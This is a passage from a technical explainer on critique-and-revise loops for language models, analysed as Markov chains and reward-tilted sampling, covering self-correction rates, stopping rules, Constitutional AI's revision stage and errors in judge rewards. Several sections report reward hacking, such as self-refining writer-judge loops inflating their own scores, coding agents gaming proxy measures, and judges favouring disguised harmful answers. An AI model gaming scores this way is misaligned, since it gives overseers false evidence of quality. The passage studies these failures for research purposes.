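With k = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the limit is 0.3/0.4 = 75% and α is 0.6. A model that starts at 50% rises to 60%, 66%, 70%, 72% and 73% over five rounds. A model that starts at 90% falls to 84% after one round and 76% after five. The limit, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only for a model that starts below it.

They tested the formula on eight models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. In each round, they showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again. They estimated k and f from a single round, and the accuracy predicted from these estimates closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value, as the formula predicts. When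 they used a perfect checker to protect every right answer, so that k = 1, accuracy rose towards 100%.

*MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and calls them a deliberate simplification. The approach doesn't require knowing how the wording changes, but it treats all right answers as interchangeable with each other, and does the same for wrong answers.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured k and f for 11 models and found that they approach their limits at very different speeds. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Llama3-8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, so by the formula 2% of its gap to the limit would remain after five rounds. DeepSeek-7B kept 95.9% and fixed 5.6%, so 60% of its gap would remain. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% in one round because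 it started above its limit of about 88%.

The prompt changes both probabilities. The 2024 paper compared three prompts for Llama3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model's initial accuracy was 62.3%. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% | 68.0% |
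| Encourages confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| Asks for errors | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 57.8% |

Asking the question again gives the highest accuracy after one round, but encouraging confidence has a higher limit over many rounds. According to the formula, the confidence prompt becomes more accurate only in the twelfth round, so the limits don't help a developer who runs five rounds choose between them. Asking for errors, the closest of the three prompts to a critic, corrects the most wrong answers but also makes nearly half of the right ones wrong.

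### Unlike questions

For a single question, the formula is exact if k and f stay the same from round to round. For a whole dataset, Yang and colleagues average over questions and assume the averages stay constant too. They checked this assumption empirically, but it can fail when questions differ.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| | Initially right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Limit |
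|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 15% | 33% |
| Average over all answers | 50% | 90% | 30% | 64% |

In the first round the averages are k = 0.9 and f = 0.3, as in the worked case, and the formula correctly predicts 60%. It then predicts 66% after two rounds and 75% in the limit, but the true values are 62% and 64%. The first round fixes most of the easy wrong answers, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly hard. The average chance of fixing one drops from 30% to 21% in the second round, although the chance for each individual question stays the same.

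Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, estimated the two rates on arithmetic problems of different depths and then changed the mix of depths. Rates pooled across depths could predict results on the new mix poorly, and using separate rates for each depth reduced the average error. A developer who measures k and f on one set of prompts therefore can't assume that the same values apply to another set.

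### Answers repaired and answers spoiled

Accuracy can rise overall even when many right answers become wrong. Reitich gave one model a worked solution written by another and had it solve the same 500 arithmetic problems again. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

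The initial accuracy determines how much spoiling a reviser can afford. If a share p of the answers is right at the start, revision helps only when

f / (1 − k) > p / (1 − p).

This is the same as starting below Upp. At an accuracy of 75%, the reviser must fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, that ratio must exceed 19. The same reviser can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, as *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also notes.

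Accuracy before and after revision usually isn't enough to recover the two rates. Reitich discusses a published test in which one round of self-correction lowered GPT-4's score from 191 to 183 out of 200. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the revision spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers and fixed anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones, which leaves f completely undetermined.

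Repairs can also be temporary. *BiVerify* (2026), which checks and corrects mathematical answers in several stages, reports that 288 initially wrong answers became right at some point. Of these, 261 were right at the end, including 13 that had switched between right and wrong more than once, and 27 were wrong again. Comparing only the first and last answers would count the 27 as never repaired, although a loop that could recognise the right versions would have kept them.

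In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reduce the damage by refining several solutions separately and returning the most common answer. Individual corrections were noisy, but the vote can still be right when a few solutions are spoiled. With eight solutions and four rounds of refinement, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0% on the MATH500 problems, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrefined solutions. Refinement used much more computation, so this comparison doesn't show that it is the better way to use a fixed amount of computation.

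Extra rounds did not always help them either. On a set of competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% after two, three, four and five rounds. A two-state chain with α between 0 and 1 can't go up and down like this. But the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests the set had 40 problems. The largest change would then be four problems, which could be chance.

### Loops that remember earlier drafts

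Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer. The reviser in Self-Refine instead reads all the earlier drafts and feedback, according to *ATLAS* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline. The responses alone therefore do not form a Markov chain.

Treating the whole history as the state makes the loop a Markov chain again, but the convergence theorem still doesn't apply. The history grows every round and never returns to an earlier value, so the chain of histories has no stationary distribution. The distribution of the current draft may still converge. If the loop keeps only the last few drafts and comments, the state has limited length and the theorem can apply to it.

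Jiang and colleagues gave models exact reports of unmet requirements and found signs of memory in the runs. They looked at 6,274 runs on length requirements that had not succeeded after four revisions. The odds of success in the next four were about 95% lower for runs whose drafts had all been repeats than for runs without repeats, after adjusting for the size of the current error and several other factors. If the runs were a Markov chain on drafts, their history would not help predict the next draft once the current one was known. But the adjustment did not cover the full text of the current draft, so this result alone doesn't establish memory. Their experiments that deleted the history while holding the draft and the feedback fixed are stronger evidence.

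The measured chance of fixing a wrong answer may fall from round to round because of the reviser's memory of earlier rounds or because of differences between questions. A developer can separate the two effects by giving the reviser identical drafts with and without their history.

### When the loop stops

The original Self-Refine experiments ran a fixed number of rounds by default, but many later versions let the critic decide when to stop. When *ATLAS* tested such a version, the critic often approved the first draft, and on most questions the loop ended after a single feedback call, so the output was mostly the base model's own.

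Under this rule, the probability that the loop returns x has two factors:

(expected number of times the critic reads x) × (probability that the critic approves x).

The first factor depends on the starting distribution and on the revisions made before the loop stops. A stationary distribution instead describes how often the loop would visit x if it ran forever.

In the running example, suppose the loop accepts every revision from the reviser that favours refusals. The critic complains about a harmful response 90% of the time and about a safe one 10% of the time. Changing only how the loop ends gives five different results.

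| How the loop ends | A, harmful | B, bland refusal | C, safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five rounds, returning the last draft | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| When the critic has no complaint | 7% | 53% | 41% |
| When a revision changes nothing | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| After five rounds, returning the earliest of the best drafts | under 0.1% | 57% | 43% |
| After five rounds, returning the latest of the best drafts | under 0.1% | 77% | 23% |

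When the critic decides when to stop, 42% of runs end before any revision. This protects helpful first drafts from the reviser, and the helpful share of output is twice what it is after five rounds. But the critic also wrongly approves a tenth of the harmful first drafts. These approved drafts make up 6% of all output and nearly all of the 7% that is harmful. Allowing more rounds can't fix this, because these runs have already ended.

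Stopping when the text no longer changes favours responses that the reviser tends to leave alone. In the formula, K(x|x), the chance that the reviser leaves the text unchanged, replaces the chance of approval. The reviser here leaves refusals unchanged 80% of the time and helpful answers 55% of the time, so this rule returns more refusals than stopping when the critic approves.

Returning the highest-scoring draft seen protects against later revisions that make the response worse, provided the score is reliable. All the safe drafts in the example have the same score, so refusals make up 57% or 77% of the output, depending on how ties are broken. If every response had a different score, longer runs would put more and more probability on the highest-scoring response the reviser can reach. This is the distribution collapse that the KL penalty is meant to prevent. If scores are noisy, longer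 runs are also more likely to include a draft whose score is too high.

Even an exact sampler loses its convergence guarantee if its score determines when it stops. The chain that redraws from the base model has a stationary distribution containing 27% harmful responses. If it stops at the first safe response, however, it becomes rejection sampling and returns no harmful responses, which a developer would prefer.

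Work on stopping rules usually aims instead to get good answers with little compute. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that three models gained less from each further round, while compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Under conditions suggested by these measurements, the best policy uses the same threshold in every round, and it consistently outperformed a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping* ends the loop only when the answer has stopped changing and a separate quality score has stopped improving. Neither rule requires the chain to be near its stationary distribution.

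### Constitutional AI's revision stage

Running a loop for every user takes a lot of compute, so developers may train a model to produce similar output in one pass. An influential early example is the first stage of the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). It started with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless, and 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model generated the rest.

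The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times. Each round used one of 16 written principles, picked at random. The loop had no acceptance step. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all the rounds, along with ordinary answers to 135,296 other prompts to preserve helpfulness. A second stage used reinforcement learning with a preference model trained partly on AI judgements.

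Each revision, paired with the original prompt, can serve as the starting point for the next round. The loop is then a Markov chain, even though the principle is chosen at random. Its kernel is the average of 16 kernels, one for each principle. This average may not be reversible even if all 16 kernels are, because they can have different stationary distributions.

The scores showed no sign of converging over four rounds. A preference model rated the revisions more harmless with every round, and less helpful. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores are less reliable at high values. When they read the responses, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They also found few evasive revisions, so their reviser differed from the one in the running example.

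Large models got nearly the same harmlessness scores when they rewrote without a critique, but small models benefited from the critiques. Bilal and colleagues likewise found that critiques raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 55.6% to 58.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's from 80.4% to 81.6%.

### What fine-tuning copies

Let m be the distribution of the training examples for a prompt, and let p_θ be the distribution of the model being trained, the student. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average of −log p_θ(x) over the examples. With enough data, this average is

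−Σ m(x) log p_θ(x) = H(m) + Σ m(x) log( m(x)/p_θ(x) ),

where H(m), the entropy of m, doesn't depend on the student. The last sum is a KL divergence, which is zero when p_θ = m. Ideal fine-tuning therefore copies the distribution of the examples, whatever it is, and doesn't move the student any closer to the loop's stationary distribution or to the reward-tilted posterior.

If the examples come from several rounds, m is a mixture of those rounds' output distributions. In the running example without an acceptance step, the share of refusals is 60.5% after one round and 69% after four. A student trained on equal numbers of revisions from rounds one to four would learn to refuse 66% of the time. Bai and colleagues trained separate models on revisions up to the first, second, third and fourth round, so each model learned from a different mixture.

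Gallego's data came from one round with a pass-or-fail score. If a student trains only on the revisions that pass, then

m(x') is proportional to Σ p(x) K(x'|x), summed over all drafts x, if x' passes,

and m(x') is zero if x' fails. These are the reviser's passing outputs. In the example they consist of 67% refusals and 33% helpful answers. Adding the safe drafts that the loop kept because their revisions failed changes this only to 65% and 35%. Applying the same filter to unrevised drafts would give the exact target, 25% and 75%.

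In practice, student models copy imperfectly because the data are finite and the same weights have to handle every prompt. Gallego also trained only a small set of added weights. His results without the acceptance step are still consistent with copying, since the distilled 7B model scored 0.65 on safety, close to the 0.72 from self-critique itself.

Gallego describes the training objective as the reverse KL divergence from the student to the posterior. His formula is

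Σ π(x) ( log π(x) − log p_θ(x) ),

which averages over the posterior π. The usual name for this is forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the student's own responses, and it is the divergence that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises. Both are zero when the student matches π exactly, but they penalise errors differently. Suppose a student never gives the harmful answer and keeps refusals and helpful answers at one to three. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target gives the harmful answer 27% of the time. Its reverse KL is only 0.32.

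After one round, the training examples are samples from m, not π, so fine-tuning on them minimises the forward KL with m in place of π.

A developer can also train in several stages, using each new student to write the drafts for the next. If the original model remains the reviser and the acceptance rule stays the same, two ideal stages of one round each give the same distribution as one run of two rounds. If the student also takes over the revising, the kernel changes with every stage, and the original loop's stationary distribution no longer predicts the result of training.

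## What exact sampling of the target would and would not guarantee

Few critique-and-revise loops meet the conditions for sampling the reward-tilted posterior. Even a loop that met all of them would give some unsafe responses, at a rate that depends on the base model, the reward and β.

### The unsafe share that remains

Suppose all unsafe responses have the same reward and every safe response scores higher by Δ. Relative to the unsafe responses, the target multiplies the weight of each safe response by exp(Δ/β), so

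odds of an unsafe response = base odds × exp(−Δ/β).

In the running example, the base odds of an unsafe response are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, Δ is log 4 and β is 1. The odds fall to 1.5/4 = 0.375, which is a probability of 27%, as before. To get one unsafe response in 1,000, exp(−Δ/β) has to be about 1/1,500, so Δ/β has to be about 7.3. If the rewards stay the same, β has to fall from 1 to 0.19. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate of unsafe responses adds about 2.3 to the required Δ/β.

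If the rewards vary but every safe response scores at least Δ above every unsafe one, the formula gives an upper limit. A gap between the average scores does not guarantee this limit. If 1% of the unsafe drafts score as high as the safe ones, the odds of an unsafe response stay above 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015, because tilting can't change the odds between responses with equal scores. About 1.5% of the output is then unsafe, however small β is.

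The formula also applies to each prompt separately. With the β that gives one unsafe response in 1,000 here, a hostile prompt that makes the base model answer unsafely 99.9% of the time (odds of 999 to 1) still makes the sampler answer unsafely 40% of the time. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one unsafe answer.

### Why a sampler has to accept some worse revisions

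A loop that can reach the posterior from any draft must sometimes make a response worse. Once its output follows the stationary distribution, the average reward is the same before and after a round, so increases and decreases must cancel on average. If no round ever lowered the reward, no round could raise it either. The loop would then never move between harmful and safe responses, so it couldn't reach the target from an arbitrary draft.

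In the running example, the exact chain that redraws from the base model replaces a harmful response with a safe one in 11% of rounds in the long run, and does the reverse in another 11%. If the chain starts from a safe draft, the response has a 15% chance of being harmful after one round, and this chance rises towards 27% with more rounds. A developer who already has a safe draft would do better to keep it, although the output would then no longer follow the posterior.

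### What a wrong reward does to the target

All this assumes that the reward is correct. Let v(x) be the true reward and e(x) the judge's error, so that r(x) = v(x) + e(x). The weight of a response is then

p(x) exp(r(x)/β) = p(x) exp(v(x)/β) × exp(e(x)/β).

Lowering β therefore strengthens the errors along with the reward.

Suppose 1% of base drafts are a disguised version of the harmful answer A and 59% are the plain version. The judge scores the plain version 0 and the safe responses log 4, as before, but it overrates the disguised version, scoring it log 16.

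| β | Harmful share with correct rewards | Harmful share with the overrated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 1/2 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/4 | 0.6% | 86% |

No value of β brings the harmful share below about 28%, although the judge is right about 99% of the base model's drafts.

Errors do less damage when they are spread evenly. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) considers true and approximate rewards that are jointly Gaussian over the base model's responses. The KL divergence between the two targets is then Var(e)/(2β²). This equals (1 − R²) times the divergence between the base distribution and the correct target, where R² is the share of the true reward's variance that the approximate reward explains. A score with an R² of 0.9 therefore removes nine tenths of the base distribution's divergence from the correct target, whatever β is.

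The judge in the example has an R² of 0.83, so the Gaussian formula predicts a divergence one sixth as large as the base distribution's. But at β = 1/4 the true divergence is three times as large, because the judge makes one rare, large error instead of many small ones. A good overall fit on ordinary drafts is weak evidence against such errors.

### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage by keeping the new distribution close to the base model, where the reward is more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this works. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

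In the best case, the error e is independent of the true reward, as when scores are equally noisy for every response. The average of exp(e/β) then cancels, and the sampler produces responses of each true quality in exactly the intended proportions.

The cancellation requires the average of exp(e/β) to be finite. This average is infinite for every β if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The target then does not exist, and J has no maximum. Real models have limited response lengths and therefore finitely many responses, so their targets exist, but a few extreme errors can dominate them.

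For example, suppose the base model produces an error above t with probability t⁻³, and a second model differs only in that one response in a hundred has an error above 1,000. The second model's average reward is higher by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15. If one response in 100,000 has an error above a million instead, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003. True quality doesn't improve in either case.

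Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13, yet it would raise the average reward by only 0.026. They could not search all sequences, so this evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

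Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on quality, which they think is likely in practice. In one example they construct, true quality has a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its variance is 4 when quality is between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. With correct rewards, tilting would raise average quality to 1 at β = 1 and to 2 at β = 1/2. With these errors, the averages are 0.46 and 0.49, because overrated mediocre responses take probability that would otherwise go to good ones.

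### How accurate the score has to be

A bound from 2026 gives the loss from tilting by the wrong reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, assume that optimisation produces the exact tilt, which is also the assumption here. In the present notation, with π_v and π_r as the targets for the true reward and the judge's reward, and J measured with the true reward, they proved that

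J(π_v) − J(π_r) ≤ C × Var(e) / (2β).

The variance is an average over a distribution of test responses, such as the base model's drafts. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under π_r, π_v or any tilt between them to its probability under that test distribution. In the disguised-answer example at β = 1/4, the variance is 0.076 but C is 86, so the bound is 13. The actual loss is 1.9, which lowers J to −0.74, below the unrevised base model's 0.55.

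This effect also appears in a real model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The experiment allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's, so the researchers could compute the tilted distribution exactly, with no sampling error. The same model was the judge, prompted to reward agreement with the user. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the exact tilt at β = 1/4.

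Correcting the judge's scores on ordinary drafts hardly helped. After the researchers replaced its scores with true ones on 256 answers drawn from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. They then drew 256 answers from what they call the envelope, which favours any response that could become common under a reward close to the judge's. With true scores on these answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%. A developer should therefore test a judge on responses that the tilt would make common as well as on typical drafts.

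The exponential weighting is part of the problem. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on what any method can achieve with an imperfect reward model, and noted that the reward-tilted posterior can fall short of the best achievable guarantee for every β. They replaced the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which grows faster when a response's probability rises far above its base probability. The optimal weight is then p(x) max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β), where λ makes the probabilities add to one. This weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the disguised-answer example, the harmful share is 4.8% with the best choice of β, compared with 28% for the reward-tilted posterior.

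Zhu and Lu are more optimistic about approximate reward models, but they study a different kind of approximation. Their samplers build a response in T steps and use a reward model to score the unfinished text. They assume that one more step changes the score by at most a fixed factor, and that each score is within a factor 1 + ε of the average score after the next step. If ε is at most proportional to 1/T, the computation needed to sample the target grows only polynomially with T. For larger ε, it can grow like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 100 steps, this factor is about 2 when ε is 1% and about 190,000 when ε is 20%.

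When the score of the finished response defines the target and is taken as given, errors in scoring unfinished text affect how long a correct sampler takes, but not which distribution it converges to. A critique-and-revise loop scores complete responses, so its scoring errors change the target.

### One model as writer, critic and judge

When the same model writes and scores, its errors as a judge may be related to its habits as a writer. Suppose the judge favours text that the model finds probable, so that its score is v(x) + κ log p(x) for some κ > 0. The target becomes

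p(x)^(1 + κ/β) exp(v(x)/β), rescaled to add to one.

As in power sampling, responses that the base model already tends to produce get extra weight. With κ = 1/2, the harmful share in the original three-response example rises from 27% to 37% at β = 1, and from 9% to 18% at β = 1/2.

Asking the model for several judgements helps little if they share the same mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculated the effect for yes-or-no questions where the judges' log-odds are Gaussian. If each judge alone is right 84% of the time, ten judges combined are right 99.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 91% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even infinitely many judges would reach only 92%, the same as two independent judges.

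An early experiment showed that a shared history can make things worse. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays for five rounds. One instance of the model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and another instance rewrote it. Each role saw either one or three earlier rounds, and the four combinations gave 92 sequences of essays per model. Three people from a pool of 23 annotators rated each essay with the same rubric, and nobody rated two essays from the same sequence.

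With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, in which the score improves but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. The gap was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human ratings of its later essays rose.

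Pan and colleagues suggest that writer and judge exploit the same misreadings of the rubric because they are the same model. The earlier conversation also mattered, because when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without it, the scores stayed close to the human ones. But a score that depends on the conversation is not a function r(x) of the response alone, and without such a function the sampling account has no fixed target to sample.

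The experiment also had no acceptance step, so the scores influenced the essays only by changing the writer's prompt, and therefore the revision kernel. The experiment shows that a loop can inflate its own scores, but it doesn't test a sampler with a stable reward. The trivia experiment does test an exact tilt with one model in both roles, but its prompt was designed to create the bias.

Researchers have more recently found reward hacking in loops with automatic tests as well. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly optimise code using feedback from running it. A proxy measure improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, a set of tasks in speeding up graphics-processor code, and in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design. A separate scoring program doesn't prevent reward hacking if it measures the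 wrong thing.

### Whether a fixed target limits over-optimisation

A good argument for sampling, even with an imperfect reward, is Faria and Smith's point that extra computation brings a sampler closer to a fixed target, whereas it moves best-of-n toward ever higher scores. Under strong assumptions, including that the rewards are roughly a mixture of normal distributions, they show that best-of-n approximates a tilt whose β falls as n grows. If nearly all drafts belong to one component with standard deviation σ, β is about 0.62σ with 16 drafts and 0.32σ with 1,024.

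Learning theory also supports the argument. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) studies a learner estimating the reward from noisy feedback. If the learner aims for a tilt with a fixed β, its loss depends on the square of its uncertainty about the reward, so halving a small uncertainty cuts the loss to a quarter. In standard models, the total loss grows only logarithmically with time.

In the disguised-answer example at β = 1, the exact sampler's harmful share approaches 32% as it keeps running, while a search for the highest score ends up with the disguised harmful answer every time. This large difference depends on β being large, and at β = 1 the harmful share would be 27% even with a perfect judge.

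At β = 1/4, a perfect judge would bring the harmful share down to 0.6%. With the flawed judge, the exact chain that redraws from the base model behaves like this:

| Rounds | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 100 | 60% |
| Limit | 86% |

The chain first replaces the plain harmful answers with safe ones. It then slowly accumulates the disguised version, which it almost never replaces. After 100 rounds it is no safer than the base model and hardly better than best-of-100, which gives a harmful answer 63% of the time. A fixed target limits over-optimisation, but the output at that limit can be far worse than the output of an earlier round. A developer who lowers β to remove the remaining harmful responses also makes the sampler more sensitive to the judge's errors.

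Measurements on real models support the argument mainly for weak reward models. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with their fixed chi-squared target on school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 drafts per problem. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the fixed target raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the fixed target by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The fixed target's results use its best β, which a developer would not know in advance. QAlign also kept improving where best-of-n got worse, but none of these methods uses critiques.

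A developer can also limit the errors directly by capping the score. With a cap of log 4, the disguised answer scores no higher than a safe one, and the harmful share at β = 1/4 falls from 86% to 3%. The cap also removes any reward for being better than merely safe. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can do harm where extreme outcomes matter, as in share trading, because a system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.
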